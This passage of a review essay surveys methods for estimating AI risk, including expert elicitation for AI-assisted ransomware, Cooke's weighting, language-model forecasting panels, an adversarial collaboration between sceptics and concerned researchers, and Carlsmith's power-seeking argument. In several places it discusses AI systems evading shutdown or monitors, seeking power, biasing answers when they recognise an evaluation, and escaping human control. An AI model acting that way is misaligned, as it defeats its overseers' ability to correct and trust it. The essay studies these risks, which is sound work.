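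Each group had settled on its own argument. Group A thought many criminals have limited technical skill, so an AI this capable would help them a lot. Group B thought hacking exercises are isolated puzzles, while real malware work involves many connected problems, and few people know how to use AI well for it. The mean of the five answers is 48%, which nobody gave as their own estimate. It would be lower if Group A had lost another member instead of Group B. One person in Group A went from 40% to 55% after the discussion, and might well have lowered their estimate in the other group.

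If everyone had answered separately, the same disagreement might have looked like scatter around 48%. The reasons show that people disagree about whether the exercises resemble real attacks. Researchers could test this by giving some people AI help with realistic tasks and comparing their results with those of people who have none.

### A ransomware estimate

The fullest application so far is to groups that break into small firms, steal their files, encrypt their systems and demand a ransom. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, first estimated how likely each step was to succeed without AI:

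| Step | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Break in through a public-facing system | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain higher privileges | 70% | 25–90% |
| Map the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collect valuable files | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keep a channel open to the attackers | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copy the files out | 85% | 70–90% |
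| Encrypt the firm's systems | 80% | 60–90% |

Multiplying the middle column gives 6.4%. A successful attack costs about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery. The ransom adds only $165,000 on average, because about 30% of victims pay and those who do pay around $550,000. With 10 criminal groups making 200 attempts a year each, the yearly damage is

$$10 \times 200 \times 0.064 \times \$0.8\text{m} \approx \$102\text{m}.$$

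Small errors compound when the probabilities of nine steps are multiplied. If every step were five percentage points more likely, the chance of success would be 11.7% and the damage $187 million. An expert could easily underestimate each step by five points, and nobody would notice from any single estimate.

To estimate the effect of AI, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI capability, giving 50 sets of numbers and reasons, and then revise them after a workshop. The experts agreed much more closely on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers, perhaps because a probability can't exceed 100%. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of capability.

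The team pooled the answers by simulation. A computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's curves, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. Pooling each factor separately can distort the result. Suppose one expert expects 5 groups with a 10% chance of success each, and another expects 50 groups with a 1% chance each. Both expect half a successful attack if each group tries once. Averaging the factors separately would give 27.5 groups with a 5.5% chance each, or about 1.5 successful attacks, which is about three times what either expert expects.

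Every expert has the same chance of being picked, so the result is still a headcount.

Nine people were also too few to cover the nine scenarios the team wanted to model, so the team added estimates from five simulated experts, all run on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the ransomware scenario, with AI as capable as the best systems of late 2025, the simulated experts' 5th and 95th percentiles for yearly damage were $8.8 million and $1.75 billion, a 200-fold range even though ransomware is a familiar crime with years of records. The nine humans expected much larger increases in damage than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and the wide range supports that advice.

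The method is also harder to apply to risks closer to existential catastrophe. It has no baseline for the risk of an AI system escaping human control, because that risk doesn't exist without AI. The steps that would lead to such an escape are also unknown, whereas security researchers can list the stages of a ransomware attack because they have seen thousands of such attacks.

### Cooke's weights

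The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known alternative to equal weights, which he called the classical model, in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Experts answer test questions from the same field as well as the real questions. The organisers know the answers to the test questions, or will know them soon, and the experts don't. For each question an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These three values divide the scale into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall in these bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

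Let $p_i$ be those expected shares and $s_i$ the shares observed over N test questions. The mismatch between them is

$$I = \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}.$$

An expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least as badly as the expert by chance. Cooke calculates it by comparing $2NI$ with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that bad luck is unlikely to explain the expert's poor result.

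A cautious expert could score well on calibration by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke adds an information score, which rewards narrow ones. If $r_i$ is the share of the question's whole scale that falls in bin i, the score for that question is

$$K = \sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{r_i},$$

averaged over the questions. An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score, and anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight.

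To keep the arithmetic short, suppose three experts answer 20 test questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and always centre their range on 50:

| | Range given | Truths in each bin | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 20 to 80 | 1, 10, 8, 1 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 60% |
| Expert B | 30 to 70 | 3, 8, 7, 2 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 40% |
| Expert C | 45 to 55 | 7, 4, 3, 6 | 0.0000001 | 1.76 | 0% |

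Expert C has by far the highest information score, but the truth fell outside C's range on 13 of the 20 test questions. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of millions, while information scores rarely differ by more than a factor of ten, so giving precise answers can't make up for being badly overconfident. If the three experts put some AI risk at 5%, 10% and 40%, the plain mean is 18.3%, while Cooke's weights give 7.0%.

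The weights depend heavily on the number of test questions. With 40 questions and the same hit rates, A's weight would rise to 89%, because B's overconfidence would be harder to attribute to chance.

A weighting rule will look good on the questions used to set its weights, so a fair comparison needs other questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, made this comparison for 33 studies. They set the weights on 80% of each study's test questions and scored the pooled answers on the rest, multiplying calibration by information. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. Their pooled answers were less well calibrated than those from equal weights, but scored higher overall because they were about twice as informative. That may suit someone choosing between two engineering designs, but someone guarding against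 a catastrophe might prefer the wider range that contains the truth more often.

### Fair test questions for AI risk

Nobody can ask test questions about past AI catastrophes. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts, that the usual ways of checking a risk model depend on observing outcomes that the model is meant to help prevent.

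The best available tests would therefore cover the parts of a risk. For the ransomware model, experts could predict an AI system's benchmark scores before its release, the total ransoms that victims will pay next year, or the result of an unpublished trial in which some people had AI help and others didn't. For loss of control, they could predict how often AI agents will evade a monitor in an experiment that nobody has run yet. It would make sense to score experts separately on each part, because a specialist in criminal gangs might deserve a high weight on the number of attackers and a low one on what a benchmark score implies.

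Even these questions can lack an agreed answer. In the sources for the ransomware model, the security company Sophos put the average ransom payment at about four times the figure from another company, Coveware, so an expert could be right by one source and badly wrong by the other.

If accuracy on the test questions is as unrelated to estimates of long-run risk as it was in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, Cooke's weights will barely change the average. They would be more useful if the questions concerned control of AI systems, because worried and unworried experts are likely to make different predictions about it. But a good record of predictions about today's systems would still be weak evidence that an expert can predict the behavior of systems capable enough to resist correction.

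### Weighting people by their reasons

Cooke's method scores people, but a more direct way to combine views by argument is to score the reasons they write. This is best tested in a subject where the answers eventually become known. The repliCATS project at the University of Melbourne uses the IDEA protocol to predict whether published social science findings will hold up when other researchers repeat the study.

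In *Predicting and Reasoning about Replicability Using Structured Groups*, Wintle and colleagues (2023) had five groups of five people assess 25 findings that other teams had already tried to repeat. The participants classified 84% correctly, and those who drew on a wider range of reasons made more accurate judgements. This gives some support to weighing reasons, though 25 people and 25 findings make a small sample, and knowledgeable people may simply give a wider range of reasons.

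In *Mathematically Aggregating Experts' Predictions of Possible Futures*, Hanea and colleagues (2021) weighted experts' predictions by such features. Their rules gave more weight to people who offered a wider range of reasons, changed their minds after discussion, gave narrower intervals or showed more prior knowledge, among other things. Suppose one person says 5% and gives four distinct reasons, and another says 20% and gives one. The plain mean is 12.5%, while weighting by the number of reasons gives 8%.

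Across three datasets, most of the rules beat the plain mean and the median. But most performed very similarly, and only a couple were consistently among the best or worst. So weighting by some sign of effort or knowledge seems to help, but there is little evidence that reasons are a better sign than the others. The rule based on reasons also counted them without checking their quality, so four bad reasons would have earned four times the weight of one decisive reason.

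In *What Do Forecasting Rationales Reveal about Thinking Patterns of Top Geopolitical Forecasters?*, Karvetski and colleagues (2022) used software to analyse written rationales from several forecasting tournaments. The best forecasters more often compared the event with similar past cases and weighed conflicting considerations against each other, and they wrote more about the past. Training and teamwork, which improve accuracy, also made people's rationales more like those of the best forecasters.

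These features may not suit AI risk. Forecasters who rely on past cases will do well on elections and wars, which have many precedents. With AI, rewarding that habit may give extra weight to the low estimates of people who say that nothing like this has happened before, even before anyone has examined their argument. Willingness to weigh conflicting considerations seems safer to reward, since people can do that whatever their estimate, but it is easy to fake once forecasters know that it earns weight.

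### Can judges recognise a good argument?

Unlike counting reasons, rating their quality requires a judge. Academic peer review is reasonable evidence of how well judges agree, because reviewers are specialists who assess long written arguments. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010) combined 48 studies in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* and found an average correlation of 0.34 between reviewers of the same manuscript. Reviewers also judge novelty and importance, so agreement on argument quality alone might be higher.

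Using more judges helps. If two judges' ratings correlate at r, the averages of two separate panels of k judges should correlate at

$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

With r at 0.34, panels of five would reach a reliability of 0.72. This measures only how closely such panels would agree with each other. If all the judges share a bias, adding more judges makes the biased rating more stable.

The classic demonstration of such a bias is *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979). They recruited 48 students, half supporters of the death penalty and half opponents. Everyone read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. The researchers swapped which method went with which conclusion for half of the students, so neither conclusion had the better method overall. Each side rated the study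 that supported its own view as better conducted and more convincing. Afterwards both sides said they had become surer of their original position.

Some of this may be reasonable, since a person with strong grounds for a belief should suspect that a study contradicting it contains a mistake. But it is a serious problem for weighing arguments about AI, because whoever chooses the judges would largely determine the answer.

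In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston found that telling people to be fair and unbiased did little to reduce their bias. It worked much better to ask whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction. A judge of AI rationales could similarly ask whether reasoning that supports a 1% risk would seem as good if it supported 30%.

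Organisers can also test judges by planting errors. Murray and colleagues secretly replaced three of the twelve probabilities in a SaferAI model, and the reasons for them, with false ones before an expert reviewed it. The expert objected to all three. But the test had only one reviewer and covered cybercrime, where experts can compare a claim with cases they know. Nobody seems to have tried it with arguments about losing control of AI.

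### Language models as the panel

Eliciting estimates from human experts is slow, and few people know both AI and the field it might disrupt. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) uses a panel of language models instead. Five copies of a model each receive a persona, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer, and write an estimate with reasons. Another copy, the mediator, summarises the answers anonymously, and then the five revise their estimates.

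The main accuracy test used three hacking benchmarks. Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's score and asked the panel to predict it from the other agents' scores and descriptions. For panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, the correlation between predicted and true scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the other agents' average score would have missed by 12 to 20 points. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the other two.

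These scores are impressive, but the questions were fairly easy. Newer models usually beat older ones, so a panel that recognises the models' names already knows much of the answer. The panel also answered only once, without feedback or revision, so the result is evidence about averaging five personas, not about the Delphi rounds. The true score fell within the panellists' plausible ranges only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

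Lorenz and Fritz also reran three human studies, two of them from SaferAI. On the malware pilot, GPT-5.1 came within 5 percentage points of Group A on average, while the two human groups were 16.6 points apart. On ransomware, the AI panels were close to the humans on probabilities but not on the number of attackers or attempts. Fritz also co-wrote the ransomware report, so that comparison isn't fully independent. The third study estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 with strong warming, both AI panels estimated about 65 millimetres and the human experts 120. For 2300, the two AI panels' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6.

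The five personas are much less diverse than five people. In the first round on ransomware, personas run on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, while the same persona run on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's feedback, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. A panel run on one model is therefore close to a single expert answering five times, and agreement among its personas is poor evidence that they are right. Lorenz and Fritz suggest treating disagreement between models as a better sign of uncertainty. That seems sensible, although different companies' models also learn from much of the same text.

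The panels' written reasons point to two problems with weighting experts by rationale. GPT-5.1 wrote 736 characters per answer, compared with 234 for the human experts, and used each of 11 common patterns of reasoning more often. A rule that rewards a wide range of reasons would therefore give it more weight than the human experts just for writing more. The patterns also explained only about 2% of the variation in estimates after accounting for the panel and the question, so people and models who reasoned in similar ways still gave quite different numbers.

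Reading the reasons did help in one case. Both AI panels had estimated that the ransom payment would be lower with AI than without it, which made no sense. Their rationales showed that most panellists had started from $165,000, the average over all victims, when the question was about the $550,000 that paying victims hand over. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1's estimate came within 6% of the human median. Reconvening nine human experts to fix one ambiguous question would have been much harder.

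A milder approach keeps people in charge. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, combined Google's Gemini with panels of six senior experts on sports training. They recorded whether the experts' reasons were compatible as well as whether their ratings matched, so two experts with different ratings could count as agreeing under certain conditions. This preserves more of the argument than a percentage does. But one facilitator coded all the reasons and settled the unclear cases, so the result depends on that person's judgement.

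Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted to know whether AI panels could stand in for scarce experts, but several had doubts. A model's estimates reflect its training data, and officials may not accept them even if they are accurate. Human groups also disagree so much that matching one of them proves little. The report also raises a concern about circularity, because the systems making the estimates are of the same kind as those being assessed, and more capable ones may recognise an evaluation and bias their answers. Later records would expose such a bias in estimates of ransom payments, but there would be no records against which to check estimates of the chance that AI systems escape human control.

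## Adversarial collaboration between sceptics and the concerned

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out what would settle their dispute. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced the term. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues define it as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. Each side normally has to describe the other's view fairly, and both agree in advance which results would change their minds. A neutral umpire often enforces these rules.

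A test can also be weaker because both sides have to accept it. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, describes how researchers may settle for a test on which every theory makes a prediction, even if it is peripheral to some of them. There is no decisive experiment to design for AI risk, so participants instead look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view of the main question.

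### Eight weeks of reading and argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tried adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, after its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had left experts and superforecasters far apart. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full results. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

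The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics had all put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and had stood out for their rationales and willingness to cooperate. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well, and the institute expected their estimates to be above 10%. It began looking for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

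The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Sceptics had extra preparation, including a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. Both groups debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The institute turned 33 into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and four into questions that participants spent about an hour on.

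The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A world in which AI permanently takes power but leaves a large population alive would not count.

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
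|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited the policy response to AI, when GPT-4 had just come out and governments were starting to pay attention. One had thought more about how often other species went extinct after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and one gave no reason. Little of the fall therefore seems to be due to the sceptics' arguments. The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so the direction of their change depends on which average is used.

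The two sides seemed to understand each other. In a survey at the end, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group's list of its opponents' best arguments largely matched the opponents' own list. This is better evidence of understanding than a vocabulary test. But the researchers judged the match themselves, and they didn't ask participants whether the other side had understood them, though some volunteered that it hadn't.

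### Scoring a crux

A good crux has to be uncertain as well as important. If an event would change someone's mind completely but almost certainly won't happen, they can expect to learn little from waiting to see whether it does. The institute therefore calculated each question's value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their own estimate.

Take the institute's example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%. If it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 15.7%. The average of these, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, has to equal her current estimate:

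$$0.35 \times 28\% + 0.65 \times 15.7\% \approx 20\%.$$

Alice can't predict whether her estimate will rise or fall, but she expects it to move by an average of 5.6 points. She gives a probability of 0.35 to a rise of 8 points and 0.65 to a fall of 4.3 points.

The institute measured the size of a move on a logarithmic scale. If $p$ is the current estimate and $q$ the new one, the move counts as

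$$D(q,p) = q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p},$$

and with $c$ as the probability that the crux resolves yes, the value of information is

$$\text{VOI} = c\,D(q_{\text{yes}},p) + (1-c)\,D(q_{\text{no}},p).$$

Alice's crux would move her estimate by an average of 5.6 points, but it has only 2.1% of the value of the best possible question, whose answer would show her whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

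Dividing by this maximum matters when comparing the two groups. Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% can matter more than one from 15% to 18%. But in the raw score, the second move counts about nine times as much as the first. The first counts for more only after each score is divided by the most that person could learn.

The value of discrimination measures how much two people can expect an answer to reduce their disagreement. A positive value means that they should end up closer together, and a negative value that they should end up further apart. For two estimates $p$ and $q$, the institute's measure of disagreement simplifies to

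$$(p-q)\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}\right),$$

the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log odds.

### The best crux closes about a twentieth of the gap

The strongest crux was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading systems can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. When the institute compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs.

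The institute illustrates the calculation with a sceptic it calls Blake and a concerned participant it calls Yael:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimate of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that the crux resolves yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Pooling their probabilities of a yes by the geometric mean of odds gives 22.2%. At that probability, learning the answer should remove 5.35% of their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues convert this to 1.2 percentage points, but the 5.35% is measured on a logarithmic scale. Weighting the last column directly by the pooled probability gives an expected gap of 21.7 percentage points, a fall of 1.0.

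A yes would push Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. The expected convergence comes from a no, which both think more likely and which would bring Yael closer to Blake by easing Yael's worry. It also depends on their disagreement about the odds. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points by Yael's probabilities but shrinks by 1.8 points by Blake's, because Blake thinks Yael overestimates the chance of a yes.

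Other questions did less to close the gap, and some would widen it:

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Expected change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25% | 1% | −5.4% |
| A robot run by AI assembles a complex model car | 20% | 5% | −2.8% |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for a year | 11.5% | 2% | −2.1% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% | +1.6% |
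| The US adopts at least 4 of 12 proposed AI policies | 65% | 15% | +7.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 20% | 3% | +10.3% |

These figures are medians, and the last column covers all the pairs. Six questions had no value for the median person in either group, including whether US economic growth would average 4% a year and whether the government would require testing of AI systems before release. Some failed because of their wording. For instance, participants cared about whether AI systems would seek power, but several thought four published demonstrations of power-seeking would be too easy to produce.

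Each group's most informative question before 2030 was about its peers. Sceptics would learn most from whether the median superforecaster came to put the risk at 5% or more, and the concerned from whether the alignment researchers had halved their estimates. So a process designed to find arguments left each side looking to a headcount of people it already trusted. This can be reasonable, since a trusted person's change of mind suggests new evidence. But the median sceptic would not change their estimate at all if the alignment researchers changed their minds.

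The sceptics' low estimates also limit how likely they can think it is that any crux would raise those estimates substantially. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to ending up at 1% or higher, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The institute also never asked about several cruxes together, so the study can't rule out that five alarming events could move a sceptic much further than any one of them.

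### Similar fears on different timetables

The groups agreed that AI would become very capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

The two groups also came closer together when the institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

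| When the first such outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(These are medians of separate answers, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%.) The concerned group therefore gave about a 40% chance to some such outcome and the sceptics about 30%. This gap is much smaller than the one between 20% and 0.12%, partly because these totals combine extinction with lesser harms. The two groups may give similar totals while fearing quite different outcomes. The median concerned participant put the chance that AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 at 12%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.02%. For a large drop in wellbeing through human misuse of AI, the sceptics' median was higher, at 4% against 2%.

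The difficulty of killing every last person doesn't explain the gap before 2100 either. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. One sceptic nevertheless wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of this should lead to the same policy, since "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'."

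### Burden of proof, speed and theory

Part of the remaining disagreement seems to be about which side has to prove its case. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned thought it was that people would survive alongside something much more intelligent, when humans have driven many less intelligent species to extinction.

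One concerned participant said that sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while the concerned list the things that must go right for it to survive. Suppose four independent things could each go wrong with probability 30%. If catastrophe requires all four, its probability is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If any one is enough, it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Two people could therefore agree on every individual probability and still differ nearly a hundredfold on the probability of catastrophe. Three sceptics named the long chain of steps as their main disagreement with the other side, which is direct but limited evidence for this explanation.

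The groups also disagreed about how quickly AI would change the world. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics thought that a long tail of tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful systems widely. The concerned gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, and the sceptics 2%, with no overlap between the groups' ranges.

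But speed can't be the whole explanation, because participants disagreed about what fast growth would mean. Ten of the 22 said it would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was close.

The third explanation is that the two groups differ in how much they trust theoretical models of the future. Both groups gave a 5% chance that there would be a theoretical solution to the alignment problem by 2030. If there were one, the median concerned participant would lower their risk estimate from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. This gap fits the explanation, but sceptics may instead have distrusted the judges, because a panel chosen by the concerned side would decide whether the solution worked.

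The METR question gives cleaner evidence because it is about a demonstration. A yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, which supports the idea that sceptics want to see dangerous behaviour before they worry about it. But the estimate would still be only 1%, so most of the gap between the two groups would remain even after the kind of evidence that sceptics say they find convincing.

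### An early answer in mathematics

One of the institute's questions appears to have resolved already. It asked whether by 2030 an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of David Hilbert's unsolved problems or an unsolved Millennium Prize Problem. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several proof-checking programs accepted every step. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium problem.

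For the question to resolve yes, the key pieces of the solution must have come from prompts to an AI system, as judged by a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). A yes seems very likely, although the panel doesn't seem to have published a ruling.

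The sceptics had the better forecast here, 20% against 10%. The median concerned participant had expected to put the risk of catastrophe at 20% after a yes and about 24% after a no, and the median sceptic at 0.12% and 0.10%. Participants therefore expected one of the most famous results in mathematics to barely change their estimates of the risk. No new estimates from the 22 participants seem to be out, so nobody can yet check whether their views changed as little as they expected.

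There are reasons to doubt that participants could predict how they would change their estimates. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would barely change their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of the policy response, one from 60% to 30%. Answers also changed when participants spent more time on them. Given ten minutes, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% if AI caused two escalating disasters. After about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%. The METR question may not resolve until the end of 2030, and participants' 2023 predictions of how they would react to it could be just as unstable.

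### Is locating a disagreement enough?

With 11 people on each side, one or two unusual participants can change a ranking. When the institute resampled its data to see how much chance mattered, only a few questions reliably kept their rank. The selection also left out people with views in the middle. The median estimate from AI researchers in the AI Impacts surveys, 5%, would have been too high for the sceptics and too low for the concerned.

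Most sceptics were generalists with forecasting records, while the concerned had worked on AI or studied it closely. A difference in how far the two camps trust theory could therefore come from their training, from their views on AI, or from forecasting tournaments, which reward people who stick to past frequencies. Adding worried superforecasters and sceptical AI researchers would help to separate these explanations. The institute could also run the same exercise on another long-run risk to see whether the two groups reason differently there too.

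The limited convergence among the 2023 participants is less of a failure than it sounds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% called it complicated. Many of those projects produced new experimental data, whereas the 2023 participants mostly had each other's arguments. The 2023 participants also did not treat each other as epistemic peers. If they had, the equal weight view would have required them to move most of the way together.

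The better defence of the project is that it narrowed the dispute. It is now hard to maintain that these sceptics hadn't heard the case for concern, or that the two sides are waiting for the same evidence. A funder can also see that theoretical work on alignment might reassure the concerned without changing the sceptics' views, while tests of dangerous behaviour would matter to both. The explanations for the rest of the gap are less certain, because the researchers drew them mainly from participants' comments and did not test them separately.

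### "AI 2027" meets "AI as Normal Technology"

A less formal collaboration reached a similar result in 2025. That April, *AI 2027* described a future in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The same month, *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that AI would spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In July, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

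In November, the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI", systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if such systems arrived within the next decade, the results would not be normal at all. On policy, they support independent audits and whistleblower protection, oppose giving current AI control of critical systems, and want governments to watch for rapid AI progress made in secret.

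Some of the agreement depends on loose wording. Both sides think it "possible" that AI will match the best humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and neither would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight by the end of 2029. People who assign very different probabilities to these outcomes could agree with either claim. The statement gives no joint estimates of catastrophe, so it can't show whether the two sides' views on risk moved closer together.

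Shared forecasts can be wrong too. The signatories expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Alpöge guided the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it doesn't refute this forecast, but it makes the forecast look much less likely to hold than it did in 2025.

The main dispute is over what happens once AI can do AI research. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will start improving itself in a loop that makes most estimates of its limits irrelevant. Kapoor and Narayanan expect the need for real-world data and feedback to slow any such loop. In a passage that Asterisk reprints, they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself in this way. That is a crux in the institute's sense, except that neither side has given it a probability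 or said how much it would change its view.

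## Argument maps: estimating AI risk premise by premise

Neither side of the *AI 2027* debate has published a probability for each step of its case. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this for one route to disaster, in which AI systems with the wrong goals take power from people. Carlsmith's report is the best-known argument map of AI risk with numbers attached. (An argument map is a diagram or model that shows which premises support or attack a conclusion.)

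*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what having power would do for them. The argument has six premises about what happens by 2070, and Carlsmith gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, invited outside reviewers to give their own probabilities, and later paid for 21 superforecasters to do the same.

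| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Superforecasters (medians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
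| 4. Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 44% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 65% | 0.00002% | 1% |

For Carlsmith the multiplication is

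$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051.$$

Carlsmith asks readers not to put much weight on these numbers. The overall estimate ranges from 1% to 40% depending on whether the premises are given low or high values, and the central estimate moves between 1% and 10% with Carlsmith's mood. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall figure to more than 10%, but doesn't seem to have published new numbers for the premises. Readers therefore can't tell which premise accounts for the increase, though an argument map should make that easy to see.

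Carlsmith includes the sixth premise because he defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation, which could happen even if everyone survived.

### Where the reviewers part ways

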